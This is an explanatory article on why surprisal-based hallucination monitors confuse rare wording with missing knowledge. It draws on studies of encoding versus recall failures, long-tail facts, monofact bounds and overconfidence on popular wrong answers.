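# Rare Words and Missing Knowledge in Language Model Surprisal

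## What surprisal measures and what can raise it

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of a text is. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability for the piece that actually comes next, so improbable text has high surprisal. A model that lacks a fact often spreads its probability over several possible answers, so researchers use surprisal and related scores to look for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. A monitor automatically flags any passage whose score passes a threshold. But probability may also be low because a word is rare in general, because the same answer has several wordings, or because many continuations would fit equally well.

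### From tokens to surprisal

The pieces are tokens, each a whole word or a fragment of one. At every position the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce the task with the opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", after which "blue", "green" or "clear" is likely and "refrigerator" or "this" is not. The surprisal of whichever token follows is

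surprisal(token) = −log₂ P(token | context)

If the model gives "blue" a probability of 1/4, its surprisal is 2 bits. A token with probability 1 has surprisal 0, and every halving of the probability adds one bit. (Some papers use the natural logarithm, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

Surprisal theory, a psychological theory that *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) traces to work by Hale in 2001 and Levy in 2008, holds that the effort of reading a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) treats a sentence's surprisal as the number of bits needed to store it under a compression scheme built from the model. The same paper notes that a high value can mean either that the sentence is unusual or that the model failed to anticipate something predictable. This ambiguity matters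 a great deal for monitors. Surprisal always depends on both the text and the model, and *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out that different models give substantially different estimates for the same words.

For a longer string the probabilities multiply and the surprisals add. Take four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1 and 1/8. The string has probability 1/64 and surprisal 6 bits, or 1.5 bits per token. Perplexity turns that average back into a number of options:

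perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

Here the perplexity is 2^1.5, about 2.8, as if the model had faced 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. Averaging keeps long texts from scoring worse just because they are long, but it also hides single doubtful words. If one token has probability 1/8 and nineteen others are certain, the perplexity is only 1.11. This is one reason to compute perplexity over the tokens of a single claim, as *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) does for one of its baselines.

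A token's probability can differ from a word's probability, because a token that spells "compute" can also begin "computer". *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) corrects for this by summing over the continuations that end the word at that point, and notes that earlier reading-time studies used uncorrected probabilities.

Entropy describes the whole distribution, before any token comes out of it. It is the average surprisal over everything the model might say next:

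entropy = −Σ P(token) × log₂ P(token)

Three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 have an entropy of 1.5 bits. Entropy has a minimum of zero, when one option has all the probability. Its maximum is log n, when n options are equally likely (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026, *Kernel Token Contradiction*).

A token's surprisal can differ from the entropy of the model's prediction. If one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, but the unlikely token has a surprisal of 3.3 bits. If a thousand tokens are equally likely, the entropy and the surprisal of whichever token appears are both about 10 bits, so the surprisal is no higher than expected. Neither measure is a probability of being correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives both formulas and warns against reading either that way without further calibration, because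 an answer with low surprisal is probable under the model but can still be false.

### Text the model writes and text it is given

A model can score text it did not write through teacher forcing, which *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes as the implicit standard for today's language models. The program feeds in the whole text at once, and the model predicts each token from the actual preceding tokens, even where it would have produced different ones. One pass yields a surprisal for every token, so researchers can compare several ready-made completions of a sentence without generating anything, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) does.

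High surprisal in generated text can have different causes, depending on how the model chooses tokens. In greedy decoding, the model takes the most probable token at each step, so surprisal is high only when even that token has a low probability, which means the probability is spread over many tokens. In sampling, the model draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so high surprisal can come from a spread-out distribution or from the chance draw of an improbable token. Over many draws from the same distribution, the average surprisal approaches the distribution's entropy.

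With supplied text, the model may also have put nearly all its probability on one token where the author wrote another. The author may have made a mistake, known something the model did not, or written in a style that was scarce in the training data. Surprisal alone does not distinguish these causes. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) separates supplied from generated text by measuring a chat-trained model on both ordinary web text and its own replies. It records each token's raw surprisal and its surprisal relative to the entropy at that position.

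Some studies score one model's output with another model's probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues object to an earlier test that did this, in which GPT-3 wrote biographies and a separate "proxy" model supplied the uncertainty scores. The proxy's uncertainty may differ from GPT-3's.

### Meaning and wording

A string of words is improbable if its meaning is improbable, or if the wording is an improbable way to express that meaning. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, make this idea precise in order to study grammar. They write a string's probability as a sum over the messages it might express, with a further term for whether the writer expressed the message grammatically. Leaving grammar aside and letting everything depend on the context gives

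P(string | context) = Σₘ P(m | context) × P(string | m, context)

where m runs over meanings. The first factor is the probability of expressing that meaning at this point, and the second is the probability of choosing these words for it. There is one departure from the original. Hu and colleagues assume for simplicity that each message has exactly one correct wording, so that "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as different messages. For spotting hallucinations that assumption has to go, since it would hide the choice of wording inside the meaning.

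If a string can have only one meaning, the sum has a single term, and the string's surprisal is the surprisal of the meaning plus the surprisal of the wording given that meaning. For example, if the meaning has probability 0.8 and the wording, given that meaning, has probability 1/8, the string has probability 0.1. Its surprisal is 3.32 bits, with 0.32 from the meaning and 3 from the wording. If the two probabilities are swapped, the total is the same, but almost all of it comes from uncertainty about what to say. A monitor that uses only the total cannot distinguish these cases.

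Four causes of a low value follow from the formula. The first is doubt about the meaning. Dentan and colleagues give the example of a model completing a price after "and $1," with high probability on both "699" and "499", which would give contradictory prices. The second is a choice between wordings, such as "an" or "the" after "$1,699 with".

Surprisal can also rise because a text could mention several things next. A biography might turn to the year a person graduated or to their field of study, even if the model has little uncertainty about either fact. Fadeeva and colleagues call this claim-type uncertainty, and distinguish it from surface-form uncertainty (which synonym to use) and from uncertainty about the claim itself. The last cause is that some requests, such as for a story or a city worth visiting, have many good answers, and a model should spread its probability over them.

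Only the first of the four, doubt, reflects missing knowledge, and the formula only partly isolates it. Wording affects the second factor, but doubt, choice of topic and openness all lower the first. Even a perfect method for merging synonyms would therefore not separate missing knowledge from freedom in what to say. That takes outside information, such as whether the question has a single right answer. The usual technical terms are epistemic uncertainty, for a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, for variation that no further knowledge would remove. Dentan and colleagues observe that token entropy does not distinguish them.

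Hu and colleagues illustrate how strongly the first factor can affect surprisal. A well-calibrated model should give "Cordelia went to the store" a lower probability than "He went to the store". Both sentences are plausible and well phrased, but people have fewer occasions to talk about someone named Cordelia. The effect can even outweigh a grammatical error. The small model GPT-2 gave the correct sentence "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because text about Earth's one moon is much more common. Errors in supplied text also raise surprisal, since a misspelling or a slip of grammar is an improbable way to express any meaning.

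### Three names for one city

Suppose someone asks two models where the novelist Stanisław Lem was born. The answer is Lviv, called Lwów in Polish and Lemberg in German. Model A knows the city and splits its probability equally among these three names, while Model B doesn't know it and splits its probability equally among Lviv, Kraków and Vilnius. For simplicity, assume each name is a single token.

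If both models answer "Lviv", each answer has a surprisal of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Both models also have an entropy over strings of 1.58 bits and a perplexity of 3. Every score based only on strings is the same for both models.

The entropy over meanings is calculated by adding up the probabilities of all the strings that share a meaning, then applying the entropy formula to the totals. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes this calculation, which semantic entropy approximates by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning. Model A's three names all refer to the same city, so their probabilities add up to 1 and its entropy over meanings is 0 bits. Model B's three strings refer to different cities, so its entropy stays at 1.58 bits.

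Real distributions are usually mixtures, so the table adds a model C.

| Model | Probabilities | Entropy over strings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lviv 1/3, Lwów 1/3, Lemberg 1/3 | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| B | Lviv 1/3, Kraków 1/3, Vilnius 1/3 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| C | Kraków 0.4, Lviv 0.3, Lwów 0.3 | 1.57 bits | 0.97 bits |

The gap between the last two columns is the part of the spread that comes from wording, which is all of it for A, none for B, and 0.60 bits for C. Model C gives the right city a total probability of 0.6, but two names share that total, so the most probable single string is "Kraków", and greedy decoding would produce that wrong answer.

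Low entropy over meanings does not make an answer true, either. A model that split all its probability over Kraków, Cracow and Krakau would also score 0 bits, though all three name the same wrong city. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, a mathematics question on which a small model's sampled answers agreed with one another but were wrong.

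Language models often vary their wording even in short factual answers. Liang and colleagues asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 3,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and drew 20 answers to each. On 59 to 67 percent of the questions, depending on the model, the answers included different wordings of the same meaning. How much the wording varied within a meaning was only weakly related to whether the answer was correct, so most of that variation is noise for a monitor.

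### Why a rare word need not be surprising

Word frequency appears nowhere in the formula for surprisal. What counts is the probability in context, and a context can settle a word completely. Suppose that "Ouagadougou" makes up one in ten million words of English text. Drawn from a frequency list, with no context at all, it would have a surprisal of about 23 bits. After "The capital of Burkina Faso is", a model that knows the fact might give it a probability of 0.95, and the surprisal drops to 0.07 bits. (Frequency corrections to surprisal work with the difference between two such figures.)

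A frequent word can also have high surprisal. "This" is one of the most frequent words in English, but it is a very unlikely continuation of the sentence about Walden Pond.

A long, rare name is often split into several tokens, and the first usually has much higher surprisal than the rest because the sentence could have continued in many other ways. After the first token, few words fit, so the remaining tokens may be almost certain. Averaging surprisal over all the tokens can therefore hide the model's uncertainty about the name.

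Rare names tend to have higher surprisal in practice. Fewer contexts make them predictable, as with Cordelia, and when a name rarely appears in the training data, the model has less chance to learn which contexts those are. Rarity raises surprisal only in these two ways. If the context determines the name and the model has learned the relevant fact, an obscure name can be as predictable as "the".

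### Measuring how well a detector works

Choosing a threshold can turn any score into a detector. For example, a monitor might check 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and flag 120, including 60 of the false ones. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, is 50 percent. Its recall, the share of false claims that it flags, is 60 percent. Its false positive rate, the share of true claims that it flags, is 60 out of 900, or 6.7 percent.

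Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same recall and false positive rate would produce 6 correct flags and 66 false alarms, a precision of about 8 percent. Dentan and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability, a leading method for scoring single claims, at thresholds strict enough that it caught at most a fifth of the false claims. Its average precision was 69 percent, so roughly three flags in ten were wrong even among the claims it rated most suspicious.

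AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on how common the bad items are. This makes it convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to how many false alarms a user will see.

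Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences from five datasets and tried to separate them by probability under GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. No score exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, including scores that corrected for length or word frequency. AUROC compares randomly chosen sentences, which usually differ in content as well as grammar. In matched pairs, where the two sentences say nearly the same thing, the models gave the grammatical one the higher probability about 80 percent of the time. The probabilities therefore reflect grammar, but differences in content obscure its effect when a single threshold is applied to all the sentences. A hallucination monitor that applies one threshold to every claim faces the same problem.

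## Missing facts and facts the model cannot recall

A language model may fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. It may never have learned the fact. But if the same model answers "the Boardwalk" when asked where Oasis first played, the fact must be stored somewhere in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of error. In an encoding failure, the model has not stored the fact, while in a recall failure it has stored the fact but cannot reliably produce it when asked. Accuracy scores don't distinguish the two, and neither does surprisal if the model spreads its probability over several bands in both cases.

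### When a model counts as knowing a fact

Outsiders cannot inspect the parameters of models such as GPT-5, and researchers disagree about how to identify facts in the parameters they can inspect. Calderon and colleagues therefore define both terms by the model's behavior. They define a fact as a link between two entities in a source text. For example, Wikipedia's article on the Scottish band Love and Money names Bobby Paterson as the bassist who helped form it. A direct question asks for the entity that comes later in the text (the bassist), and a reverse question asks for the earlier one (the band).

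The model answers each question eight times, and a second model grades the answers. The question's grade is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

with partly correct and ungradable answers left out. A model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5. The two definitions are then:

- A model encodes a fact if it passes *at least one* of two tasks that resemble its training text.
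- A model knows a fact if it passes *all four* of a set of ordinary questions.

Both encoding tasks begin with the source article, cut off just before the answer. In one, the model completes the sentence. In the other, a direct question replaces the unfinished sentence, because a model trained to chat may continue a sentence in some other reasonable way. The four ordinary questions omit the article. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in conversational English. To know a fact, the model must therefore handle both rephrased and reverse questions, such as naming the band when given the bassist.

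Calderon and colleagues test knowledge with and without thinking, which is text a model generates for its own use before it answers. They never allow thinking in the encoding tasks, because a model could then work out a fact it had not stored. They combine the results to sort facts into five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
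|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | 4.0 | 1.6 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | yes | no, even with thinking | 12.2 | 10.9 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | yes | yes, without thinking | 61.6 | 72.2 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 21.5 | 14.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

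### Stored but out of reach

The figures come from WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 Wikipedia facts. Each fact has the six prompts described above and a multiple-choice version of each ordinary question, for a total of ten. Running thirteen models on the benchmark with and without thinking produced more than 4 million graded responses.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34 percent of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro 26 percent. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 25 to 33 percent.) Even with thinking, GPT-5 had about three recall failures for every encoding failure, and Gemini 3 Pro about seven. In the smallest models, encoding failures were more common than recall failures. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85 to 23 percent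 of facts, but recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent because the larger models had trouble recalling many of the additional facts they had encoded.

Popularity matters much more for recall than for encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the unpopular facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It could directly recall 63.3 percent of the unpopular facts it had encoded and 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had encoded, a gap of 21 points. All the frontier models showed this pattern.

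The direction of a question also affects recall. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74 percent. With multiple-choice questions, the disadvantage of reverse questions disappeared, and nine of the thirteen models did better on them. So a model can often recognize an answer that it cannot produce. None of 104 statistical tests detected a difference between the close and the conversational phrasings. But the tests compared overall success rates, so they would miss a case where the model fails equally often with both phrasings but on different facts.

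Thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models trained to think had encoded but did not know directly. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored, much as a person may recall a name by going over related things. These models became more consistently correct with thinking, which cannot be explained by thinking merely varying the answers so that a correct one turns up now and then. The models could also be deducing the answers from other facts, but Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely because questions such as where Oasis first played need no chain of reasoning, and because thinking recovered at most a fifth of the facts that a model had not encoded. The Gemma models, which think only when prompted to, gained occasional correct answers but became less consistent.

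### How much weight the definitions can bear

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because passing at least one of two tasks is easier than answering all four questions correctly. Suppose that a model passes any prompt about a popular fact with probability 0.9 and any prompt about a rare fact with probability 0.8, independently each time. It would encode 99 percent of the popular facts and 96 percent of the rare ones, but know only 66 and 41 percent. The gap between popular and rare facts would be 3 points in encoding and 25 in recall, even though the example assumes that storing and recalling are equally hard. Real results are not independent, so the actual distortion is smaller, but the 21-point gap should not be taken at face value.

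Separate results for the two directions allow a rough correction. By the full definition, GPT-5 cannot directly recall about 35 percent of the facts it has encoded. Counting only the direct questions lowers the figure to 17 percent. That is still about four times its rate of encoding failure, so the main finding holds, though less strongly.

A model might also pass an encoding task by guessing. The article text before the answer has a median length of 100 words, and a hundred words about a Glasgow band narrow down its genre or its members' nationality considerably. During the benchmark's construction, a language model discarded answers that looked guessable, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14 percent of the facts from the same passages, so the passages alone don't make the answers obvious. But larger models also guess better, so guessing may still explain some of the successes of the models that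 scored 95 percent or more. A sharper test would use facts from after a model's training, because any success on those would have to be a guess.

The 95 percent figure also doesn't estimate how much of the world's knowledge these models hold, because the benchmark covers only Wikipedia, which developers very likely include in training, and deliberately targets facts that models had probably encoded. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, object more generally that fixed questions only reveal knowledge that somebody thought to ask about. They prompted 20 models to list facts about an entity and compared the lists with facts taken from its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. No model stated more than 35 percent of the reference facts. This measures what models list when prompted, which may leave out facts they have encoded.

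The biggest gap for monitors is that Calderon and colleagues did not test whether surprisal differs between encoding failures and recall failures. They used sampled answers, not token probabilities, which most of the companies do not release. Surprisal could differ, since a model that has stored an answer may give it some probability without outputting it.

### Earlier studies of the long tail

Before 2026, researchers mostly attributed errors about long-tail entities (people, places and things that rarely appear in training data) to missing knowledge. The most thorough evidence came from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They took trivia questions, such as where Dante was born, and counted the training documents that mention both the entity in the question (Dante) and the one in the answer (Florence). BLOOM, an open model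 with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues found evidence that questions about obscure things are not inherently harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and so did language models when the prompt included the right paragraph. The second result also bears on surprisal. The models could use obscure facts when the prompt supplied them, which suggests that the rare names themselves were not the obstacle.

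To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues drew 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents from a web corpus, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the remaining text, about 70 percent of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those that had few, because the original model already did badly on them. The retrained model was slightly worse overall because it was trained on less text, but that alone would not explain why accuracy fell most on the questions that lost the most documents.

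Kandpal and colleagues also found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. By extrapolating this trend, they estimated that human-level accuracy would require an implausibly large model, with a quadrillion parameters in one passage of the paper and more than a quintillion in another.

At about the same time, Mallen and colleagues built a question set called PopQA, using an entity's popularity on Wikipedia instead of document counts. According to Kandpal and colleagues, accuracy was again closely tied to frequency, and the model again did better on rare entities when it could look things up.

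*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 models on 18,171 questions built from databases of films, books, academic work and general knowledge. The study ranked entities by popularity and divided them into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. For films, the head had 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail 7.5 million. GPT-4 correctly answered 40.3 percent of questions about head entities, 33.4 percent about torso entities and 19.0 percent about tail entities. The prompt allowed "unsure" as an answer. GPT-4 answered "unsure" or gave no answer for 36 percent of head questions and 65 percent of tail questions, so it gave fewer wrong answers about the tail than about the head, while Llama 2 gave more wrong answers about the tail.

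A famous work can displace an obscure one in a model's answers. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a much better-known novel with the same title. The correct answer was Stuart Woods. The error doesn't show whether GPT-4 had stored the fact about Woods because, as Sun and colleagues noted, a model may give a false answer even when the correct one is in its parameters.

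The 2026 results make that caveat the main explanation, at least for frontier models and Wikipedia facts. The earlier explanation may still have been right for the models of its day. In the three smallest Gemma models, popularity affected encoding at least about as much as recall, and many of the models that Kandpal and colleagues tested were of similar size or smaller. Their deletion experiment shows that a model trained without the relevant text cannot answer. It does not show why a model fails when its training data includes a few relevant documents, which is where the two explanations differ.

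### Facts seen only once

Separate theoretical work concerns how many errors a model must make even if its training text contains none. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict from other facts, such as that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Sums are not arbitrary in this sense, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic.

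A classic method due to Good and Turing estimates what share of new statements from the same source as the training data would contain facts missing from that data. The estimate is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate. This works because, if one statement is removed from the training data at random, its fact is new to the remaining data exactly when no other statement repeats it. If 20 percent of training statements contain a fact that appears only once, about 20 percent of new statements should contain new facts.

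Next, suppose the model is calibrated, meaning that if we group statements by the probability the model assigns them, the total probability of each group matches how often its statements occur in real text. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would not be calibrated, because it would give those facts a total probability of 1, when they make up only 80 percent of real text. So a calibrated model must give about 20 percent of its probability to statements outside its training data. Among these, plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two, so nearly all of that 20 percent goes to falsehoods.

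The formal result holds with probability of at least 99 percent over the choice of training data:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. The term before it is negligible for lunches, since there are countless false things to say about who ate what and where. It is not always negligible. For birthdays, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, which makes the term 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound then says almost nothing.

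Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach birthdays by another route, which also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Their method is to turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability exceeds a threshold, which is what a surprisal monitor does. In its simplest form, without prompts, the result is

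error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, the ratio of valid statements to possible errors is only 1/364. Read backwards, the inequality looks like good news for monitors, since a calibrated model that seldom makes errors must have probabilities that separate true statements from false ones. But the false statements in this test are a uniform sample of all possible errors. A monitor has to catch the errors that a model actually generates, and those tend to be the ones the model finds probable.

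Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the idea on models small enough to control completely. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often records repeated. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. The hallucination rate could be lower than the monofact rate without breaking the bound because miscalibration also rose. Language models fine-tuned on invented biographies also hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data.

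If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, making it less calibrated should reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns repeated 5 percent of the biographies ten times each near the end of training, which made the small model T5 overconfident about them, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40 percent. In two versions of GPT-2, the same repetition increased hallucination near the end of training and reduced it only at the start, by 8 to 10 percent. The theory does not predict this difference. Miao and Kearns use the bound as a guide and do not test it strictly, so their results support the general relationship but not the exact formula.

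The monofact argument is about facts that are missing from the training data, and it uses facts that appear only once to estimate how many are missing. It does not claim that models get the one-off facts themselves wrong, so it is compatible with the WikiProfile finding that models have stored most rare facts. Kalai and Vempala add that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear several times, such as the titles of published articles. Errors about those facts must have another cause, and recall failure is an obvious candidate. The bound applies to models before post-training, the later stage that teaches them to follow instructions. Post-training can reduce hallucination but worsen calibration.

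### Ways of counting rarity

All these studies relate errors to rarity, but each counts something different.

| Work | Measure of frequency |
|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Training documents that mention both entities |
| PopQA | The entity's popularity on Wikipedia |
| Sun and colleagues | Views or votes, or else the number of recorded facts or works |
| Calderon and colleagues | Views of the source page on Wikipedia |
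| Kalai and Vempala | Appearances of the fact itself in training data |

An entity's count in a database and its count in training text are not interchangeable. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for millions of entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts. It counted how often each entity appears in Wikidata and how often any of its names appears in Dolma, an 11-terabyte corpus used to train the open OLMo models. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was only 0.29. Someone who uses Wikidata to find rare entities will therefore include many that are common in the training text and miss many that are rare in it.

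Some of the mismatch may come from the corpus count, because a search for an obscure John Smith also counts mentions of every other John Smith. Training corpora agree with one another much better. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the correlations between the rankings were 0.87 to 0.97. This suggests that an open corpus is a fairly good substitute for a secret one, and that a database is a poor substitute for either. Calderon and colleagues accept that page views are also an imperfect measure, and expect a more direct one to widen their popularity gap.

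Whether a study counts names or facts matters most. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of either entity alone was no longer related to accuracy. Two famous names can be part of a fact that almost no one has written down, and measuring how rare the words are would not reveal that.

Whether a model confirms a fact can depend on the order of the names as well as how often each name appears. He and colleagues asked OLMo 2 to confirm true statements about married couples in which one person had more than 100,000 mentions in Dolma and the other fewer than 1,000. The model confirmed 71 percent when the famous person came first ("Is A married to B?") and 45 percent when the same couples were in the opposite order. When both people were famous, the order made no significant difference. This is in some tension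 with WikiProfile, where models recognized reversed facts without trouble, but WikiProfile defines direction by the order of the names in an article, not by which name is rarer.

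## Confidence about rare names

Language models make more mistakes about rare entities than about famous ones. If token probability fell along with accuracy, a monitor could catch those mistakes by flagging low-probability tokens. Rarer names do tend to get lower probabilities when they appear on their own. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested 22 open models on names without any question and averaged the log-probabilities of each name's tokens. The averages tended to rise with visits to the entity's Wikipedia page, with rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.85 across models. But a name's probability on its own only measures how rare the name is. A monitor scores names inside answers, where the probability also depends on the question and on what the model has learned.

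### Four combinations

The name in an answer can be common or rare, and the model may or may not have learned the fact. The table gives an idealized example of each combination, using questions about who directed a film.

| Name in the answer | The model knows the fact | The model does not know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Common | It names Steven Spielberg for *Jaws*. The probability is high and the answer is true, so the monitor rightly stays silent. | It names Spielberg for an obscure film by someone else. The probability is high and the answer is false, so **the monitor misses an error**. |
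| Rare | It names Xawery Żuławski for *Polish-Russian War*. The probability is low and the answer is true, so **the monitor raises a false alarm**. | It guesses a little-known director, wrongly. The probability is low and the answer is false, so the monitor rightly flags it. |

A probability threshold misses errors when the model gives a common name for a fact it hasn't learned, and raises false alarms when the model gives a rare name for a fact it has learned. False alarms are avoidable in principle, because context can make even a rare name almost certain, as with Ouagadougou. They happen when the model has learned the fact weakly or splits its probability between spellings such as Żuławski and Zulawski. Missed errors are harder to fix because the score doesn't distinguish them from a correct answer about *Jaws*.

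### Familiar wrong answers

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on missed errors. It tested six models on questions built from Wikidata, which ask for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. The models were ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5), Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Confidence was the average probability of the answer's tokens. The table shows accuracy and then average confidence for three of the models, in percent.

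| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94 / 99 | 72 / 95 | 35 / 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72 / 90 | 36 / 79 | 13 / 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21 / 75 | 12 / 79 | 4 / 79 |

Confidence falls much less than accuracy, and for Qwen2.5 7B it doesn't fall at all. Some of the excess confidence comes from averaging over a name's tokens, since the later tokens are nearly certain and raise the average even when the first is uncertain. This effect may be largest for famous names, because a model trained on thousands of occurrences of a name can easily complete it once it has begun.

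Ni and colleagues then asked what confidence depends on. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of language editions of Wikipedia that have a page about it, and the link between two entities by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. Because these measures overlap, the researchers calculated partial correlations. They ranked the answers on each measure, removed whatever the other measures could predict, and correlated what was left.

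The number of shared articles had the strongest link with confidence, with partial correlations of 0.17 to 0.60 for films and 0.36 to 0.61 for songs. Those figures include right answers, which have both more shared articles and higher confidence. But the link remained among wrong answers alone, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.50 for films and 0.14 to 0.66 for songs. So a model tends to be more confident in a wrong director who often appears in articles with the film, as its producer might. The link was just as strong in larger Qwen2.5 models as in smaller ones.

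Among correct answers, the same correlation was positive but mostly weak, between 0.01 and 0.29 for films and songs. False alarms on rare but known facts would produce a positive correlation. It may be weak partly because nearly all correct answers were confident and well connected, which leaves little variation to correlate.

Wrong answers clearly tended to be more popular than the right ones only for basketball players' birthplaces, though the paper's summary is that wrong answers in general tend to be more popular or more closely tied to the question. If fame played no role, a wrong answer would still be more famous than the right one about half the time. In the five open models, the wrong answer was more famous in 48 to 64 percent of errors about films, 44 to 60 percent about songs, and 69 to 79 percent about birthplaces. ChatGPT's wrong film directors were more obscure than the right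 ones, with pages in a median of 5 languages against 21. Its wrong birthplaces were better known than the true ones, with a median of 186 languages against 75, and it gave the same few cities repeatedly. A big city is a sensible guess for a player's birthplace because many players come from big cities, but there is no equally sensible guess for a film's director.

The basketball set also shows almost no link between confidence and shared articles among wrong answers (−0.10 to 0.04 in the three models with enough correct answers to analyze). Ni and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variation, since players and their birthplaces rarely appear in the same article. The player's fame did have some effect, with partial correlations of about 0.16, so the models tended to be more confident in wrong birthplaces for better-known players.

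### How much popularity improves a monitor

Ni and colleagues next trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer is right from its confidence and the popularity measures. Average confidence on wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

Most of that improvement does not depend on popularity. Isotonic regression, a standard correction that uses only confidence, replaces each confidence value with the accuracy of training answers at about that value. It lowered confidence on wrong answers to 0.305, about nine tenths of the full reduction. Its calibration error was 0.038, lower than with popularity. A model that is consistently overconfident needs its scores lowered, and any method that learns from labeled answers can do that.

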